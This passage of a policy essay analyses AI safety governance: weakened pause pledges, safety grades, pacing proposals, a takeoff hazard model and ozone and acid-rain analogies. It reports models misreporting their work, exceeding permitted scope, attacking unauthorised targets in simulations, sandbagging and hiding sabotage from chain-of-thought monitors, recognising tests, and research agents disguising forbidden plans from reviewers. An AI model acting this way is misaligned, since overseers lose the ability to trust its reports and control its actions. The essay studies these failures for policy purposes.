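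The limit here was missing information. OpenAI could not have neglected a measure against a failure nobody had seen, so the limit wasn't unwillingness. It wasn't a deep unsolved problem either, since ordinary training helped once OpenAI knew what to train for. This is the favorable case of Cotton-Barratt's narrowing curves, and it depends on the first failure being mild.

### Weakened pledges and low grades

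Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made pausing conditional on what competitors do.

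This is the clearest evidence of unwillingness to use known measures, because a pause needs no new science. Companies that would stop if their rivals did are in the same position as the two companies in the example above.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is also weak evidence that the problem is unsolved. The pledge would have restricted Anthropic only if its safeguards fell behind capabilities, so dropping it suggests that Anthropic saw a real chance of falling short, or of being unable to show that its safeguards were adequate.

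For the *AI Safety Index*, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the practices of nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

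Much of what the better companies do is public, so the gap between a C+ and an F is some evidence that the weaker companies are less willing to adopt known measures. The Institute also lists improvements that it thinks would take relatively modest effort, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publishing safety frameworks and xAI connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. These steps don't require research breakthroughs, though smaller companies have less money and fewer staff for them.

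The gap between a C+ and an A is harder to interpret. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company got more than a C− and most got a D or lower. In the previous edition every company got a D or an F, according to Fortune (2025). Reviewers called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". They doubted two of the main research programmes, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Their doubts concern the science, so even a fully willing company would have had no proven plan to adopt.

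The grades shouldn't carry too much weight, because they depend on the panel's judgment and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. They also combine governance, transparency and technical work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they don't certify how safely any model performs.

### A shelved model and less readable reasoning

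OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks without stopping early. According to Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

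OpenAI gave up a product launch, so unwillingness doesn't explain this case. It had no model that was both persistent and obedient enough, and it didn't know why the new one had got worse. By the rough test above, the problem was unsolved.

It is less clear how deeply unsolved the problem is. If OpenAI could have trained a more timid model that stayed within scope, the tax was finite and equal to the persistence the model would have lost. Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds as if it came close. OpenAI intends to keep the same base model and correct the faults with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good behaviour. If a version built on that base passes the same tests within a few months, the problem was expensive and slow to fix, but existing methods could solve it.

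The loss of readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence for an unsolved problem. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage too. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages inside ordinary text.

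In this case OpenAI was willing to use a known measure. It had extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which it said took significant computing power. But the method works less well on a more capable model, and OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

The limit here could still turn out to be unwillingness to use a known measure. Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth, which OpenAI says explains little or none of the decline in readability. If OpenAI is wrong, a developer could keep its models readable by giving up the technique and whatever performance comes with it.

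OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better alignment when the model has become better at avoiding them. OpenAI argues that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and that OpenAI's other tests also show improvement.

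### Tests that models recognise

The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result from the same model when it ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity scenarios before release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra carried out a full attack on targets it had no permission to attack in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Eastern Eye reported. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was not allowed and did it anyway.

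The developer says that Astra stays within its permitted scope better than Sol, but the government's testers saw Astra leave that scope almost five times as often. Part of the difference may come from skill, because the figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of them even if it is no more inclined to try. The missing safeguards are less likely to explain the difference if Sol also ran without them.

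The Institute suggested another possible explanation: Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. A model that suspects its surroundings aren't real might see no harm in an attack, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. A model could also behave well because it suspects someone is watching, in which case the test hides the danger. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which happened.

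When models can recognise tests, developers lose the evidence they would need to tell whether the limit is an unsolved problem or unwillingness to use known measures, so this case fits neither category. A company could devote substantial resources to safety, pass its own evaluations and still not know whether it had done enough.

### Automated alignment researchers

If the limit is finding safety methods, AI systems might ease it by doing the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking.

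For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the failure. It combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one score got zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitoring agent barred the research agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

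According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Searches guided by only one test did not produce improvements that carried over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. On all seven failures the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

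In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72 percent for the released model. The 65 percent is probably inflated, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit.

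Taken at face value, these results mean the safety tax on measurable failures is low and falling. If a few days of computing can remove much of a model's tendency to deceive, a developer that ships a deceptive model does so mostly because it is unwilling to pay for the computing.

However, the researchers measured general ability in three areas, and the score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. This lost performance is a safety tax that a developer would notice. Other abilities, which the researchers did not measure, may also have declined.

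The experiments also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models better at long and difficult work. The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and frontier models are far larger. The Opus 4.8 experiment gives some reassurance that the results hold in larger models, but it doesn't address later training.

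The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. OpenAI's findings about Astra make that a serious worry, since automated safety research would become hard to trust when developers needed it most.

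The agents' largest limitation is that they can only work on failures that someone can measure. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and others appear only in tasks that run for days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. MIRI's argument is about failures of this kind in systems that don't exist yet, so success on the ten known failures does little to answer it.

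Governance has the same limitation, since rules need tests to refer to. This study would make it harder for companies to tell legislators that fixing deception, as measured by a public test, is too expensive. It doesn't help legislators with failures that have no test.

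## How governance buys time for research and what the time is worth

Some safety research takes time that money can't replace. Governance can provide that time by making all developers slow down together. Whether this helps depends on how much researchers learn during the delay and how dangerous the systems people keep using in the meantime are. Gan models three racing companies and assigns numbers to both factors, presenting them as assumptions in a scenario rather than estimates.

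### A model of takeoff

Gan defines the takeoff period as the time from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and scores capability from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

In Gan's model, each company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, so a rule that limits capability research shifts computing power to serving customers, and any safety gain comes only from the extra time.

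Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of capability research. Better systems also speed up the research by helping with it, and by the end of takeoff the same computing power achieves ten times as much as at the start. At full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes the last three of the 18 months.

The hazard has two sources. Having a capable system in use adds danger every month, even if nobody trains anything new. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds danger with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

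hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly hazard from having a system of the current capability, k is the hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the number of units gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause in training sets v to zero but leaves h unchanged.

In the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research adds 1.03 and multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Two years multiply it by about 0.13. Extra computing power is a poor replacement for time, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Quadrupling the safety share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

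### The value of a month

Slowing down by a month gives researchers another month to learn before more dangerous systems arrive, but it also exposes everyone to existing systems for longer. Gan defines the value of a month as the net fall in cumulative hazard per month of delay. At full speed, the extra knowledge removes 0.108 and the extra exposure adds 0.026, so a month is worth about 0.083 (the two parts are rounded). Cumulative hazard starts at 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and one month of delay lowers that chance to about 73 percent.

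The table shows what happens when one rule on capability research binds all three companies.

| Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving research delays the end of takeoff by only four months, partly because a slower company has more computing power when it reaches each level of capability. The 7.7 percent row is the companies' best common rule if the delay is capped at 12 months. Those 12 months lower the probability of catastrophe by an average of 2.3 percentage points each, and the next 39 lower it by about 1 point each because there is less hazard left to remove.

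The last row shows the rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff. They would stop there because another month would reduce the hazard by only 0.0025, too little to make up for receiving their profits a month later. This calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits of AI that people would have to wait longer for.

A month is worth less if AI is less dangerous. If going at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's value falls to 0.017, or about 1.3 percentage points. A month is also worth less if the same danger comes in a shorter period. With a nine-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, each month of exposure adds more risk, and a month is worth a little over half the baseline.

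### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). In it, outside assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped the risk each company could run, as judged by those assessors, the chance could fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers only as an example.

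Gan also needed to know how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan treated the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with computing power frozen too, and worked backwards to estimate the rate. A year's learning has to cut the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Exposure during the pause adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

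The multiplier of 0.36 is the value that makes a one-year pause achieve what the AI Futures Project guessed its risk caps would achieve, so it is not evidence that real safety research works that fast. Gan also counts hazard only until takeoff ends, which assumes the danger is over by then.

### When time and research are complements

With better methods, researchers would learn more from each month of safety work. Gan's results show how the benefit of a 12-month pause changes with this rate of learning.

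| Rate of learning (baseline = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk with a pause | Benefit of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 60% | 26 points |
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 1.25 | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 1.5 | 51% | 15% | 36 points |
| 2 | 32% | 6% | 26 points |

Raising the rate of learning from 0.75 to 1 lowers the risk by 11 points without a pause and by 20 points with one, so time and better research are complements. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers the risk by about 20 points without a pause and by 10 with one, so they are substitutes. The switch comes at around 1.25. The threshold model switched in the same way as success became more likely. (The table holds the companies' speed constant, although racing companies would speed up as the risk fell.)

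If safety researchers learn nothing during a pause, it only exposes people to existing systems for longer, and in Gan's model delay then raises the risk at every speed. Delay can raise the risk even when researchers are learning. This happens if all the hazard comes from systems in use and stronger systems are no more dangerous than existing ones, because holding back the stronger ones then prevents no harm.

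Delay can also last too long. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is risk only while capability is above the threshold, so during a pause the risk continues until the threshold catches up. For example, if the threshold rises at half of racing speed and the leading firm is above it by six months of racing progress, the pause has to last 12 months. If the threshold rises at three-quarters of racing speed, eight months is enough. Any further pause is wasted, since the firms could advance as fast as the threshold rises without adding risk.

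Real researchers can't see such a threshold, so they wouldn't know when to stop waiting. The model still shows that faster research shortens the pause governments need to impose.

### The case for an extra year or two

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. This is a smaller request than asking governments to slow development now.

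The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and being able to slow it down is a good response. They are unsure how well the claims will hold up, but recommend preparing anyway with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown.

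Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an actual slowdown two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what badly behaved agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

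Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to check that work, without halting training. His three steps were evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments.

An Anthropic co-founder argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for interpretability, more testing, and running AI companies' operations more carefully.

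In Gan's scenario, a one-year delay greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe but still leaves it at 40 to 47 percent, depending on how governments impose the delay. Getting it down to 6 percent takes more than four extra years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) similarly objected on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He said that even with AI helping them, researchers were more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

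Amodei and Lifland both want more time for research but disagree about how quickly researchers will learn, and no experiment has settled the question. The automated researchers in the previous section made fast progress on ten known failures, which lends Amodei some support, but Lifland worries about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Whether researchers need better models first

One objection to slowing down is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, so a delay holds them back too. Amodei agrees that this was true of the pause some people proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to teach researchers a great deal.

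The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra months are worth more later in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. One of its criticisms of a fixed limit on research computing is that most of the extra time comes while systems are still fairly weak.

With Gan's baseline numbers, however, an early pause is safer than a later one. The chance of catastrophe is about 67 percent if the 12-month pause starts halfway up the capability scale, compared with 40 percent if it comes at the start. The 67 percent figure isn't in the paper; it comes from solving Gan's equations for this case. By the halfway point, a quarter of the hazard has already passed, and people spend the pause living with a much more dangerous system.

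This result relies on Gan's assumption that a month of safety research teaches the same amount at every level of capability. For the later pause to do as well as the early one, researchers would have to learn about four times as fast during it. That might be realistic if AI systems do most of the research, but people would then have to trust the work of the same systems they distrusted enough to pause.

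### What the pauses of 2026 bought

OpenAI's training pause in August lasted only two weeks, but that was long enough for the fixes described in the previous section. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development work and paused work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted its large training run.

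According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks were enough to fix known weaknesses in computer security, but developing a test that such a model can't recognise is a research problem with no obvious completion date.

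*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, though safety, security and alignment work is exempt.

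Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, including two on 9 November. Outsiders could not see the original start date, and the company alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Still, there is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had listed it as a risk in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement can have legal consequences, and even the blog's author believed that something in the schedule had changed.

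Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. These figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, with wide uncertainty.

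The longer wait, 60 to 90 days, has been proposed as legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing of the frontier. The wait is the speed limit, and an agency could lengthen it.

In Gan's 75 percent scenario, a three-day delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by about a fifth of a percentage point, while a four-month delay from halving research would lower it by nine percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that the proposed law would do far more than the pretraining delay. Anthropic's six-week delay may help more by improving protection against theft, which Gan's model doesn't include.

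### Computing power that piles up

Companies continue to receive new chips during a pause. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples over a year, so research runs twice as fast when it resumes after a 12-month pause. Solving the equations for such a pause at the start of takeoff shows that the remaining work takes 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only five months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 52 percent, compared with the 40 percent Gan gets when computing power also freezes.

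The AI Futures Project points to two other ways AI development could continue during a pause. Companies could generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

Governments could reduce the catch-up by limiting research after the pause ends. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with some exceptions. Regulators would then have less need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used its safety computing power to improve capabilities would be giving the results to its rivals.

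The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum once the arrangement led to safety progress without too much capability progress. It would allow exceptions to publication because companies might otherwise keep their best code and algorithms out of the safety work. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. According to the earlier table, that is fast enough for the extra research and time to partly substitute for each other, though using both is still safer than using either alone.

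Gan may also overstate the problem of piled-up chips, since safety learning in the model depends on the share of computing power, not the total. If a larger stock also helped safety researchers, some of the chips that accumulate during a pause would be useful to them.

### Rivals that keep going

A company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to win its customers, investors and researchers. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

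Companies can't easily write the common rule themselves. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that US antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors restricting output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. This is a reason to involve the government even if every company wants to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed Amodei's call. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

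A law that binds American companies still leaves Chinese ones free to continue. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. If American models stop improving, Chinese developers have less to learn from and slow down too.

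The ChinaTalk analysis concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from release could preserve the lead, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would give researchers less of the time they need. Nobody has tried a national slowdown, so these conclusions are inferred from what Chinese developers have gained by following American ones.

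If a delay of several months is enough, the United States could plausibly impose it alone. If Lifland is right that a delay of many years is needed, China would have to slow down too, because the American lead is much shorter than that. In September neither government was interested. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

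## How cheaper safety techniques make regulation easier to pass

President Trump rejected a slowdown because it could mean losing ground to a rival, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Most rules also cost money, because developers pay to comply and governments pay to check that they have. Each of these drawbacks gives somebody a reason to oppose the rule.

Technical research can lower the costs of regulation. Better safety methods make compliance cheaper, and better monitoring makes enforcement cheaper. Both also reduce the competitive disadvantage of following a rule, because a company that complies gives up less and a rival that breaks the rule is easier to catch.

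### When a rule passes

As a simple model, suppose that a rule passes if

B > C + E + K

where B is the value that legislators place on the rule's benefits, C is the cost of compliance, E is the cost of enforcement and K is the cost in competitiveness. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and legislators value the rule at 100.

| | Compliance | Enforcement | Competitiveness | Total | Result |
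|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new research | 60 | 24 | 36 | 120 | Defeated |
| Compliance cost halved | 30 | 24 | 36 | 90 | Passed |
| Enforcement cost halved | 60 | 12 | 36 | 108 | Defeated |

Halving the compliance cost is enough to pass the rule, but halving the enforcement cost isn't. Suppose a public campaign raises the value legislators place on the rule from 100 to 110. The campaign fails on its own because the total cost is still 120, but it succeeds if research also halves the enforcement cost, which lowers the total to 108. Here the research and the campaign are complements. If the compliance cost had already fallen to 30, the rule would pass without either.

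A law may be unnecessary if the safety method is cheap. If each developer gains 10 from the method because it has fewer accidents of its own, it will adopt the method voluntarily once the cost falls below 10. With the other costs as in the top row, the law passes once compliance costs less than 40, so it is both needed and possible only when the method costs between 10 and 40. Research that cuts the cost from 60 to 30 therefore makes the law passable, but a further cut to 5 makes it mostly unnecessary.

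The model treats all costs alike, but politicians consider who bears a cost as well as how large it is. Companies know what a rule will cost them and can pay lobbyists to oppose it, while the people it protects may never notice the benefit.

### Showing that a demand can be met

Legislators rarely know what it would cost companies to comply with a safety rule, and often can't tell whether companies could comply at all. The obvious people to ask are the companies. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argues that researchers can change this by anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling governance demands.

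A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some large-scale effect, for example to be fair or not to lead to human extinction. Legitimising a demand means making it widely understood that it is likely to become a legal or professional standard. Laws usually have to look achievable to pass, so researchers can legitimise a demand by publishing ways to meet it before it becomes urgent.

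If the techniques needed to meet a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim, sincerely or not, that nobody could meet it. That claim is harder to make if the techniques are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. A company that meets the demand also shows that its competitors could, though it may have to break with them to do so. Critch warns researchers against exaggerating how complete their solutions are, since that would undermine the trust on which the argument depends.

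Critch scored research areas from 1 to 10 for how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability scored 8, while robustness to changing conditions scored 1. Critch notes that technology companies already have a strong incentive to work on robustness because they need robust systems to sell products. In the model above, companies would adopt robustness measures without a law.

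On this account, some technical progress has to come before a law is politically viable. Two environmental cases show how far that holds.

### Ozone: which came first

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998.

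On one account, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed the Montreal Protocol because it already had a substitute to sell. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, notes that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, thought the treaty came first and pushed industry in directions it had considered impossible two years earlier.

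*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested the two accounts by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely substitutes, and comparing them with counts for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes, and the number wasn't rising. After the treaty it rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group. Comparing the substitutes with a weighted blend of the other chemicals instead gave a rise of about 135 percent.

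Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had developed substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty before patenting them, they would have rushed to file in the months after the signing, before competitors did. Of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before.

DuPont began looking for alternatives to CFCs in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. According to Dugoua, manufacturers ended this research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and that with those incentives substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years.

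Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) write in *There's Money in the Air* that this concession greatly strengthened the case for phasing out CFCs. But the alternatives were still unavailable when governments signed. In March 1988, company officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

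Early research made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate by giving negotiators a believable date for when substitutes would be ready, and the treaty then got companies to turn laboratory chemicals into products. As substitutes became cheaper, governments could agree to more, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete ban. Falkner (2005) likewise attributes the pace of the phase-out to the producers' new technologies and their customers' plans for switching. If AI is similar, an unfinished safety method could help a law pass, but someone credible would have to say when the method would be ready.

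Substitutes for CFCs were only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. DuPont also stood to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers would pay the difference, but each would pay little because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. The gains went to a few large companies that could influence the talks.

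### Cheap cuts and strategic claims

The easiest CFC cuts happened without a treaty. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants could replace many aerosols at almost no cost. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols in 1977. Dugoua found no sign that the aerosol rules or consumer pressure led to research on the 14 substitutes, which were for harder uses such as refrigeration. A law that requires only cheap alternatives may do little to encourage the development of those that aren't yet cheap.

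The case also shows why legislators should be careful with claims that a rule is impractical. In 1975 DuPont argued that restricting CFCs was impractical because of the cost to the economy. A spokesman estimated that related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year and employed more than 200,000 people. In 1986, facing stricter US regulation and the prospect of a new market, DuPont said that substitutes were about five years away.

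DuPont's position had some basis, since the substitutes were more expensive. But their price per tonne was a poor guide to the cost of the phase-out. Many electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, and never bought the substitute that DuPont had planned to sell them.

Estimates of the total cost varied widely even after the treaty was in force. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put it at about $2 billion a year in the United States. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), which was critical of the phase-out, estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or about $4 billion to $10 billion a year.

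Manufacturers stopped developing CFC substitutes because no regulation was coming, and the lack of substitutes made regulation look expensive. Public research grants might have broken this cycle, but Dugoua knows of none. Legislators face a similar problem with AI, because the companies they want to regulate also do much of the safety research. Independent research can therefore help a law pass even if it only confirms what the companies privately know.

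### Sulphur dioxide: cheaper than anyone expected

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants causes acid rain. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level of about 26 million. They used a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits, and plants that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to plants that can't.

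Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, collected estimates of what the programme would cost in 2010, in dollars of the year 2000:

| Date of estimate | Source | Cost in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Edison Electric Institute | $7.5 billion |
| 1990 | Environmental Protection Agency | $6.1 billion |
| 1998 | Electric Power Research Institute | $1.7 billion |
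| 1998 | Resources for the Future | $1.1 billion |

The low costs can't have helped the law to pass, because nobody knew about them in 1990. They also didn't come mainly from research on pollution control. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces a substantial part of the savings to the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made it cheap to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. Of the 263 generating units that the law covered first, about half switched or blended fuels and only 10 percent installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas. New technology also helped, and the programme itself prompted some of it.

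The trading system helped the law pass. Economists had argued that it would be much cheaper than telling every plant what to install, and later studies put the savings at 15 to 90 percent. President George H. W. Bush's advisers offered him cuts of 6, 8 or 10 million tons. The cost seemed to start rising steeply at about 7 or 8 million, but he chose 10. Chan and colleagues think that without trading, the administration probably wouldn't have endorsed a cut that large and Congress wouldn't have passed it.

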